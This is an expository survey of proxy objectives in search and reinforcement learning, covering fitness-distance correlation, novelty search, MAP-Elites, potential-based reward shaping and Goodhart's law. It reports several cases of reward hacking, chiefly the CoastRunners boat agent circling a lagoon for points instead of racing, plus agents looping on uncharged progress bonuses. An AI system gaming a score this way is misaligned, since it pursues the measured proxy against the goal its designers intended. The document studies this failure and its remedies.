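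Autocorrelation doesn't measure whether the slopes lead to the optimum. One function counts the ones in a 20-bit string. Another, a trap, scores 19 with no ones, loses a point for each added one, and scores 20 when all the bits are ones. Both have an autocorrelation of 0.90 to two decimal places, but the best-neighbour climber solves the first from every start and the second from only 21 of about a million strings. The autocorrelations match because the trap is the count turned upside down everywhere except at the all-ones string, which the walk almost never visits.

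A low correlation isn't conclusive either. Altenberg (1997) points out in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* that an evolutionary search can make rapid progress with no correlation between the scores of parents and offspring. This can happen if better parents have more variable offspring, so that some are still improvements.

Even a landscape with a single peak can be hard. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed score functions that add up terms involving at most three bits each. From a certain starting string, the length of every uphill path to a peak grows exponentially with the number of bits. They cite a landscape by Horn, Goldberg and Deb as an earlier example of long climbs. A short path doesn't guarantee a fast search, because the climber may not take it. *When is local search both effective and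 efficient?* (2024) discusses "semismooth" landscapes, which have one peak and a short ascent to it from everywhere. Local search is still not always efficient on them.

### Fitness–distance correlation

Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a measure that does take direction into account. It is the correlation between a candidate's score F and its distance D from the nearest global optimum:

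$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, D)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_D}.$$

For strings, the distance is usually the number of bits that differ. If r is −0.15 or lower, scores rise towards the optimum and the problem counts as easy. If r is 0.15 or higher, scores tend to rise away from the optimum and the problem counts as misleading. Problems in between count as difficult, although Jones recommended examining a plot of scores against distances for them.

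Over all 32 strings of the five-bit trap, the average score is 1.69 and the average distance from 11111 is 2.5. Their covariance is 0.78 and their standard deviations are 1.18 and 1.12, so the correlation r between score and distance is 0.59, and the trap is correctly classed as misleading. If 11111 were excluded, r would be exactly 1. For a function that counts ones, r is −1.

Jones and Forrest reported that the measure correctly classified some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as difficult. Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), calls it "a remarkably reliable indicator", even though it uses no knowledge of how the algorithm works.

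Altenberg showed that the measure can fail because it doesn't take the algorithm into account. His test function gives lower scores to strings with more switches between 0 and 1, after a correction that hides any pattern in the plot of scores against distances. Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged but turns a string close to the optimum into one far from it, so r is practically zero, which implies that the problem should be difficult. But his genetic algorithm used crossover, which cuts two parent strings at the same point and exchanges their ends. This can join a run of ones from one parent to a run of ones from the other, and each such step reduces the number of switches.

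The algorithm found the optimum in all 200 runs with 24 bits and in 41% of runs with 50 bits. In the successful 50-bit runs, it tested about a million of the 10^15 possible strings. When Altenberg redefined distance in terms of crossovers, the correlation accurately predicted this success.

The maze shows the same problem with distance. The closeness score is b − d, so its correlation with the straight-line distance d is −1, and by the usual thresholds the hard map would be classed as easy. The relevant distance is the number of changes needed to turn a network into one that solves the maze, which nobody knows before finding a solution. Jones and Forrest likewise offered their measure for problems with known global maxima. It can help explain why a search failed, but it is much less useful for choosing a proxy for an unsolved problem.

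### Mazes without walls

Novelty search explores every kind of behaviour it can find, so if there are too many kinds, it may never reach the useful ones. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the outer walls of the hard map. Robots could then score well on novelty by driving in slightly different directions across the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Only 5 of 100 novelty searches succeeded, which is not significantly better than the 2 of 100 successes for searches that rewarded closeness to the goal. So the walls had been making novelty a good proxy by limiting what robots could do.

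This is a serious objection to novelty search as a general method, but it doesn't make closeness to the goal a better proxy. Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more broadly that objectives become less informative as they become more ambitious. The medium and hard maps fit this claim, but two mazes aren't enough to establish it. Lehman and Stanley also tested a simulated two-legged robot, which walked 4.0 metres on average after novelty search and 2.9 metres after selection for distance. They didn't claim that novelty search is better in general, and acknowledged that it doesn't tend to refine the solutions it finds.

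One response is to reward novelty and performance together. Lehman and Stanley describe an experiment by Jean-Baptiste Mouret (2009) in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while the combination found more exact solutions. Quality-diversity methods develop this idea by looking for many different solutions, each good of its kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the space of behaviours into cells and stores the best candidate found so far in each cell, called its "elite". The algorithm repeatedly picks an elite, makes a random change to a copy of it, and works out which cell the result belongs in. The new candidate is stored in that cell if the cell is empty or its elite has a lower score.

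MAP-Elites can solve the 20-bit trap if it groups strings into cells by their number of ones. A string with nineteen ones scores zero, but it stays in the archive because it competes only with other strings that have nineteen ones. A search that starts from all zeros and flips one random bit at a time reaches all ones after at most about 1,500 changes on average. If the cells instead depend only on the first bit, the search gets stuck with two elites, the string of all zeros and the string with a single one at the front. A fixed set of cells prevents the endless exploration seen in the open maze, but the designer still has to choose useful cells.

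### Archives for language models

Researchers have combined these methods with language models in two ways. In the first, the model supplies the changes. In systems such as AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores them. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies this approach to algorithms for cosmology, describes MAP-Elites as a core component of such systems. A different operator gives a different landscape, as in Jones's work, so two programs that differ in hundreds of characters can be neighbours if a model is likely to rewrite one into the other.

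However, an archive can store only what the operator produces. *DEI* (2026) argues that each model has its own distribution over programs, shaped by its training, and that running more copies of the same model does not add a different way of generating ideas. For example, the earlier system Digital Red Queen used MAP-Elites to evolve programs against the champions of previous rounds, but relied on a single model for all its variations.

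The second use is in training the model itself. Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more reliable by concentrating probability on a few of the solutions it could already produce. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) tried to prevent this loss of variety in a 4-billion-parameter model that writes database queries. Before training, they used MAP-Elites to build an archive for 1,000 questions. The original model proposed the queries, and each cell represented a different approach to a question and kept the shortest correct query. They then trained the model with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, and added a small loss to encourage the model to keep assigning probability to the archived queries.

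With one attempt at each test question from BIRD, the collection used for training, the original model was right 25% of the time and all the trained models 52–56%. With 128 attempts, the original model solved 73.6% of the questions at least once. Ordinary GRPO and two of the alternatives solved 68–69%, while EliteReplay solved 74.8%. Another alternative, MaxRL, solved 73.7%, but found 6.2 different correct strategies per question, compared with 9.1 for EliteReplay.

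These experiments differ from the maze because the original model could already solve most of the questions, and the archive mainly protected its less common solutions during training. The results therefore don't show that an archive would get a language model out of a deceptive dead end. EliteReplay also lost some of the original model's solutions. On questions with two valid interpretations, it produced correct queries for both in 27% of cases with 128 attempts, which was nearly twice the rate of the best alternative but below the original model's 37%.

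## Rewards for partial progress in cycling and boat racing

In reinforcement learning, a task has a sparse reward if almost every attempt earns the same score. The classic example is a combination lock. The agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two actions, and earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. An attempt with 19 right choices earns the same reward as one with none. An agent that picks at random opens the lock about once in 2^20 attempts, which is just over a million. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), an agent that doesn't adapt its exploration needs a number of attempts that grows as 2 to the power of the number of choices.

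If p_i is the probability of making the right choice at step i, the expected return is the product of all 20 probabilities. At a random policy, its slope with respect to each p_i is 2^−19, or about two millionths, so raising any p_i slightly raises the expected return. But a policy gradient method's estimate of the slope stays at zero until an attempt succeeds, and the chance of any success in 100,000 attempts is only 9%.

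Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress. Scoring each step of a language model's reasoning is one form of it. Suppose the lock gives a reward of 1 for each right choice and ends the attempt at the first wrong one. The agent learns at least one more right choice from each failed attempt, and if it remembers them, it opens the lock within 21 attempts. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a similar gap for a chain of states. With 20 states on each side of the start, its formulas imply that learning takes at least 1,048,575 samples with the task's reward alone, 840 with a bonus for exploration, and at most 42 with both that bonus and a shaping reward.

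Extra rewards can also lead the agent away from the solution. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock problem with 100 steps and ten actions at each, which random play solves with probability 10^−100. The lock has a small reward that is easy to collect, but collecting it rules out the large reward in the same attempt.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

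Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, and while it kept falling off, it had almost no chance of reaching the goal by luck. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm later trained an agent that balanced and reached the goal.

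Circling earned reward because the bicycle moved closer to the goal during half of each lap. Suppose the agent had earned one point for each metre it moved closer and lost none for moving away. A lap with a radius of 20 metres brings it 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so 25 laps earn 1,000 points. That is as much as it would earn by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

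The fault is easiest to see on a straight track, with a bonus of 1 for each step forward and no penalty for a step back. One step forward and one back earns 1 and leaves the agent where it started. If the agent can repeat this forever, its total reward has no limit. Discounting makes the total finite but doesn't remove the problem. If each reward counts for 1% less than one a step earlier, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 50. Walking straight to a goal ten steps away, with a reward of 10 for reaching it, is worth about 19, including the bonuses on the way.

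The bonus makes this proxy easy to improve because the agent gets feedback from its first steps. However, the policy that scores highest on it is to circle. A better search method would have helped in the maze, but here it would only lead the agent to circle sooner.

### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by the AI company OpenAI, describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

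The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought it raced better than people.

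DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. Randløv and Alstrøm added their bonus to help the bicycle agent reach a goal, whereas the points for hitting targets replaced a reward for finishing. In both cases, the agent could collect the same reward repeatedly. If each target had counted only once, the boat agent would have had to leave the lagoon after hitting its three targets to score more.

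The boat's circling is a clear case of reward hacking, but OpenAI did not report how often the agent finished the race earlier in training. Performance on the intended objective may therefore have been low throughout, rather than falling as the score rose. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or adding human feedback, and thought that even a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling.

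### Potential-based shaping

A designer can keep the bonus for progress and stop the circling by charging for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, such as minus its distance from the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's usual reward plus

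$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. The theorem says that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run from s_0 to s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

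The first step adds γΦ(s_1) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, leaving γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s_0). In a run that never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the potential is bounded, so the total is again −Φ(s_0). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the policies keep their order. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

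On the straight track, let Φ be the number of steps from the start. Without discounting, a step forward earns 1 and a step back earns −1, so stepping forward and back a thousand times earns nothing overall. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward earns 0.99. The step back earns −1, but it comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.99 and the total is again zero.

Klassen's version of the track has three steps that cost 1 each, and a final step that pays 100. The bonus for each of the first three steps forward is 3, and the corresponding potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well. Without discounting, the returns are:

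| Behaviour | No shaping | Bonus for steps forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten steps forward and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The bonus makes the detour the better choice. Potential-based shaping adds 9 to both returns, so the detour still costs 20.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. Loops help to explain why. If rewards are not discounted and the agent can get from any state to any other, a bonus is a difference of potentials exactly when the bonuses around every loop add up to zero. If the total around some loop is positive, then in any task whose own rewards are small enough, the agent will get more reward by going round that loop than by finishing. If the total is negative, the bonus can discourage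 an agent whose task is to go round the loop, such as a robot that patrols a building.

Other kinds of bonus or penalty may still be harmless in a particular task. For instance, a penalty for stepping back does no harm on the straight track, where stepping back is already a mistake, but it could steer the agent away from the shortest route in a maze where that route begins with a step back. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

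Under the theorem, adding a potential-based term preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer starts with. The CoastRunners score already favours circling the lagoon, so adding such a term to it would leave circling optimal. The designer would first need a reward for finishing the race.

### How much shaping speeds up learning

The ideal potential is the return that an optimal policy would earn from each state. With this potential, every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an agent can tell them apart by looking one step ahead. Shaping generally helps more when the potential is better. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) proves this for one algorithm, which uses the shaping reward to rule out parts of the state space. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*,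 found that they could predict how much shaping would change the learning time of two common algorithms. They used a measure that is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best action if it judges later states by random play.

But even an ideal potential can fail. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used one on an empty 25-by-25 grid with Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated return for every action in every state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent learned quickly when all the estimates started at zero, but hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

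If the agent's value estimates start at 1, every action it tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try them all, often several times. If they start at −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. On its first update, an estimate rises only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ) times the starting value. Müller and Kudenko therefore added a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode by a fixed amount, but not which states the potential favours. In a second grid experiment, which used a distance-based potential, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting estimates.

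Obstacles create a different problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on nine-by-nine grids with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. A line of wall or lava with a single opening crossed each grid, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward from the task. The agents saw only a small square of the grid around them. Two rewards used potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. A third gave a reward for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it, as in the bicycle example. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per cell.

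| Reward | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bonus with no charge for retreat | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the uncharged bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two squares forever would earn them a discounted total of about 2, comparable to the return from reaching the goal.

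The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grids because the agents' main difficulty there was finding the opening. Without shaping, the agent had not crossed the line in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The straight-line potential is another form of the maze's closeness score, and it often favours steps towards the lava rather than the opening. It does not change the optimal policy, and it made no clear difference to learning on these grids.

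Both potentials also increased deaths early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 23% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. This happened because the potential must be zero where an episode ends. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal has a potential of −0.5. Stepping into lava raises this to zero and earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards have the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has rarely reached the goal learns mostly from the reward of each step.

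With the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs on the wall grids got stuck in loops and never learned, although every run without shaping learned. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with about 2.1 for one that reached the goal. A negative potential has this effect because standing still at −1 earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step. Discounting cancels these small rewards over a full episode, but PPO learns largely from shorter stretches of an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising the potential by 1, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so that reward can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

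### Reward functions written by language models

Writing a good shaping reward takes time and knowledge of the task, so researchers have begun to use language models to do it. In the best-known system, Eureka, GPT-4 writes the reward as program code, agents train on it, and an evolutionary search improves the code. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka matched human experts in 83% of 29 environments, one of which involved spinning a pen in a robot hand. But Eureka judges a reward by coarse measures such as the success rate. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting policies reach the final goal but often follow the task's instructions poorly. The system it proposes adds a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to watch the agent's behaviour and suggest corrections.

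Language models can also write reward functions with the same flaw as the one in the bicycle example. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to write rewards for grid tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. One of its reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned about as much as the maximum reward for the task itself. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes.

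Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its code. After a 500-episode trial, the model received the success rate, the average reward, a list of common faults and automatic warnings. One warning appeared when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First version | After revision | Written by people |
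|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most where agents rarely succeeded without it and the task had clear intermediate steps. On the last two tasks, every kind of shaping lowered the success rate.

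The list of faults seems to have mattered more than the warnings. When the model received only the numbers, revised rewards led to 69% success on the first task and 12% on the second. Adding the list without the warnings raised this to 88% and 71%. The warning about high reward and low success could do harm. In a small test with three runs each, removing it raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%, probably because the warning had prompted changes to rewards that were already working. Wang and colleagues also compared revised rewards with first versions written with the list already in the prompt, using Haiku and two larger models. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

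These rewards are ordinary code and don't have to be potential-based, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, instead used a model's judgements to build a potential. From pairs of images of a simulated robot arm, a small vision-language model chose the one that showed more progress. They trained a neural network on these choices to score images. They then compared two ways of combining such scores with the task's own reward, adding them directly or treating them as a potential.

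Both methods sped up learning to open a window and a microwave. In three other tasks, directly adding the scores interfered with learning good policies, while the potential still helped. In one of those three, pressing a button, the model's choices were right only 59% of the time. In two further tasks its choices were no better than chance, but the potential still did slightly better than the task's reward alone. When Müller and Kudenko reversed every label in one task, the agent started slowly but still learned the task.

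The potential in these experiments changed as new labels arrived. Policy invariance also holds for changing potentials, but the estimates the agent has already learned may no longer fit once the potential changes. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), it is unresolved how the speed at which a shaping reward adapts relates to the stability of learning.

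The potential-based version also needs a correct task reward, though it can be sparse. In the robot tasks, a program could check whether the window or the microwave was open. The direct method was originally meant for tasks with no such reward, where the learned scores have to define the goal as well as guide the agent towards it. A potential can't define the goal, because it adds the same amount to the return of every policy.

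## Proxy rewards in small decision problems without local optima

A proxy reward can also fail when there is no loop to exploit and no local optimum to get stuck in. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied decision problems small enough for a computer to find the best policy for any reward function. They optimised proxies with increasing strength and tracked the intended objective, which peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

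### Expected return as a linear function

These problems are finite Markov decision processes. Each has a finite set of states and actions, a distribution over starting states, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for each action in each state, and γ is the discount factor. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state:

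$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its reward:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

A policy's expected return is a linear function of its occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Every local optimum of a linear function on this polytope is also a global optimum, because the straight line from any point to a better one stays inside the polytope, and the function increases all the way along it.

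The landscape has a different shape if the coordinates are the policy's action probabilities. In a two-step version of the combination lock, where a wrong choice ends the attempt, the expected undiscounted return is p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly at each step. The policy (0, 0) has an expected return of 0, and (1, 1) has an expected return of 1. The policy halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has an expected return of only 0.25, which is below the average of those two returns, 0.5, so the return is not concave in these probabilities. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives the policy (0.5, 1), whose expected return is 0.5.

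At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, although the policy is as bad as possible. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that, when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, a policy with almost no upward slope in any direction is nearly optimal, as long as it spends enough time in the states that an optimal policy visits. The policy (0, 0) never reaches the second step, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

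Neural networks complicate optimisation further because the map from their parameters to occupancy measures is highly non-convex. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) conclude in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that training these networks is always a search for a local optimum. Karwowski and colleagues avoided this problem by using value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the best return from each state instead of searching over policy parameters.

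### A triangle of policies

Suppose the polytope is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2.5, −1). At a point (x, y), the proxy's value is x and the intended objective's value is 0.6x + 0.8y. The proxy rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the intended objective in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart.

| Point | Proxy | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
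| (2.25, 0), where ascent meets the edge | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| (2.5, −1), the end | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| (2, 1), the best corner for the intended objective | 2 | 2 |

Steepest ascent on the proxy starts at (0, 0) and moves straight to the right, which raises both objectives. At (2.25, 0) it meets the edge between the other two corners and can't continue in that direction. It can then raise the proxy only by moving down the edge to (2.5, −1), which increases the proxy by 0.25 and reduces the intended objective by 0.65.

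The ascent ends at the proxy's global maximum, as it did for the linear classifier with the distant outlier. If the designer had rotated the proxy's direction by only 15 degrees towards the intended one, the ascent would have turned up the edge instead of down and finished at a much better point, (2, 1).

Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation for polytopes with more dimensions. Inside the polytope, steepest ascent on the proxy raises the intended objective whenever the angle between the two is below 90 degrees. At a face, the ascent turns to follow the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face, which may point away from the intended objective. Each new face forces another turn that could lower the intended objective. They also proved that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later stretches run closer to right angles with the proxy,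 so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

Applying this to real reward functions requires a way to measure the angle between two of them. A reward function is a vector with one number for each pair of state and action, but part of this vector doesn't affect how policies rank. With two states and two actions, for example, the vector has four numbers, while the occupancy measures lie in a plane. Any component of the reward at right angles to that plane adds the same amount to every policy's return. These components are exactly the potential-based shaping terms of Ng and colleagues. The projected angle is the angle between two rewards after removing these components from both. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

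### How often the intended objective fell

The experiments covered plain grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff along the bottom, binary trees, and problems with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each problem, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions. They used one as the intended reward and mixed the other into it in varying proportions to make ten proxies.

They varied the optimisation pressure in two ways, both controlled by a number α:

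- Maximal causal entropy adds a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy reward, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in each state. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the sum.
- Boltzmann rationality first works out Q\*(s, a), the proxy return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q\*(s, a)/α).

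The policy is nearly random when α is large and nearly optimal for the proxy when α is close to zero. The optimisation pressure is e^(−α), which rises from 0 towards 1 as α falls to zero.

To measure the damage, they rescaled the intended objective so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is the rescaled objective's highest value at any pressure minus its value at full pressure. In the triangle, the objective drops by 0.65 out of a range of 2, so the normalised drop height is 0.325.

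The drop was above zero in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. This figure depends on the mix of problems and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Small drops were much more common than large ones.

In a follow-up on the random problems, proxies at a larger angle had bigger drops and earlier peaks, as expected from the geometry. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. In the triangle, too, the outcome depends on both the angle and the slope of the edge. The number of states made no significant difference, so these experiments give no evidence that the problem goes away in larger environments.

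### Stopping before the fall

Suppose the designers don't know the intended reward R₀ but do know that its projected angle from the proxy R₁ is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a move from policy A to policy B lowers the return of at least one reward function within that angle exactly when

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_B) - J_{R_1}(\pi_A)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_B} - \eta^{\pi_A} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert,$$

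where MR₁ is the proxy after projection. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance in the polytope. Their rule is to stop before the first step for which this inequality holds.

In the triangle, the threshold is sin 53° ≈ 0.8. The proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance along the first stretch, so the ascent continues. Moving down the edge would raise it by only about 0.24 per unit, so the ascent stops at (2.25, 0), where the intended value is 1.35, compared with 0.7 at the end of the edge.

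The rule guarantees that no step lowers the intended objective, provided θ is large enough. If the gain per unit of distance never increases, the stopping point also has the best worst case of any policy along the path. But the rule can stop too early. An intended direction of (0.6, −0.8) is also 53 degrees from the proxy, and moving down the edge would raise that objective from 1.35 to 2.3. The rule misses this gain because it stops at the same point in both cases.

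In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it gave considerably less intended return than optimising the proxy fully. The table shows this loss for maximal causal entropy. Boltzmann rationality gave similar results.

| Type of problem | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
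| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Stopping early often lost reward even where full optimisation would have caused a drop. Based on a line fitted to those cases, stopping early gained reward on average only when the drop was more than about a fifth of the full range, although individual results varied widely. The stopping rule therefore makes most sense where a fall in the intended objective would be much worse than a missed gain.

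The stopping rule also depends on a good estimate of θ. If the estimate is too low, the intended objective may fall as far as it would have without the rule, while an estimate that is too high only stops the ascent sooner. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive evaluations of the intended reward, such as expert judgement. When the ascent stops, designers could also gather more information, improve the proxy and continue. If the proxy's error shrinks towards zero, this process provably ends at the best policy for the intended reward.

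### The frontier of trade-offs

An informal argument from online discussions of Goodhart's law offers a broader explanation for the rise and fall. In a system that nobody has optimised, several things can usually be improved at once, so pushing up a proxy has a roughly random effect on everything else. Systematic harm starts only at the Pareto frontier, where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. Most real institutions and products are already close to this frontier because people have been improving them for years, so optimising a new proxy may do harm from the start.

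In the triangle, the frontier is the edge from (2, 1) to (2.5, −1). The ascent starts far from this edge and does not lower the intended objective until it gets there. If the ascent started at (2, 1), the intended objective would fall immediately, from 2 to 0.7.

The argument does not hold as a strict rule in three dimensions, though. Suppose the proxy is x + z, the intended objective is −0.5x + y + z, and z has a ceiling. Steepest ascent on the proxy raises x and z together, which also raises the intended objective. When z reaches its ceiling, the ascent continues in x alone, which lowers the intended objective. Raising x and y together would still improve both objectives, so this decline begins before the search reaches the frontier.

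*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which the trade-offs come from limited resources. The world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a lower bound, and the resources limit how far they can all be increased. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If the process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out must be at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts.

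Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises from 16 to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

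Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the harm has no limit. Their condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states within the budget that reach at least that level is compact, ignoring the lower bounds on the attributes. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, this guarantee fails for at least some proxy.

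In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his example, the attributes are x and y, utility is x + y, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither attribute below zero. The proxy counts only x, so optimising it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the process starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first ends in harm. It also rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends violates compactness but keeps the states in the same order, so starting at (3, 3) still ends in harm.

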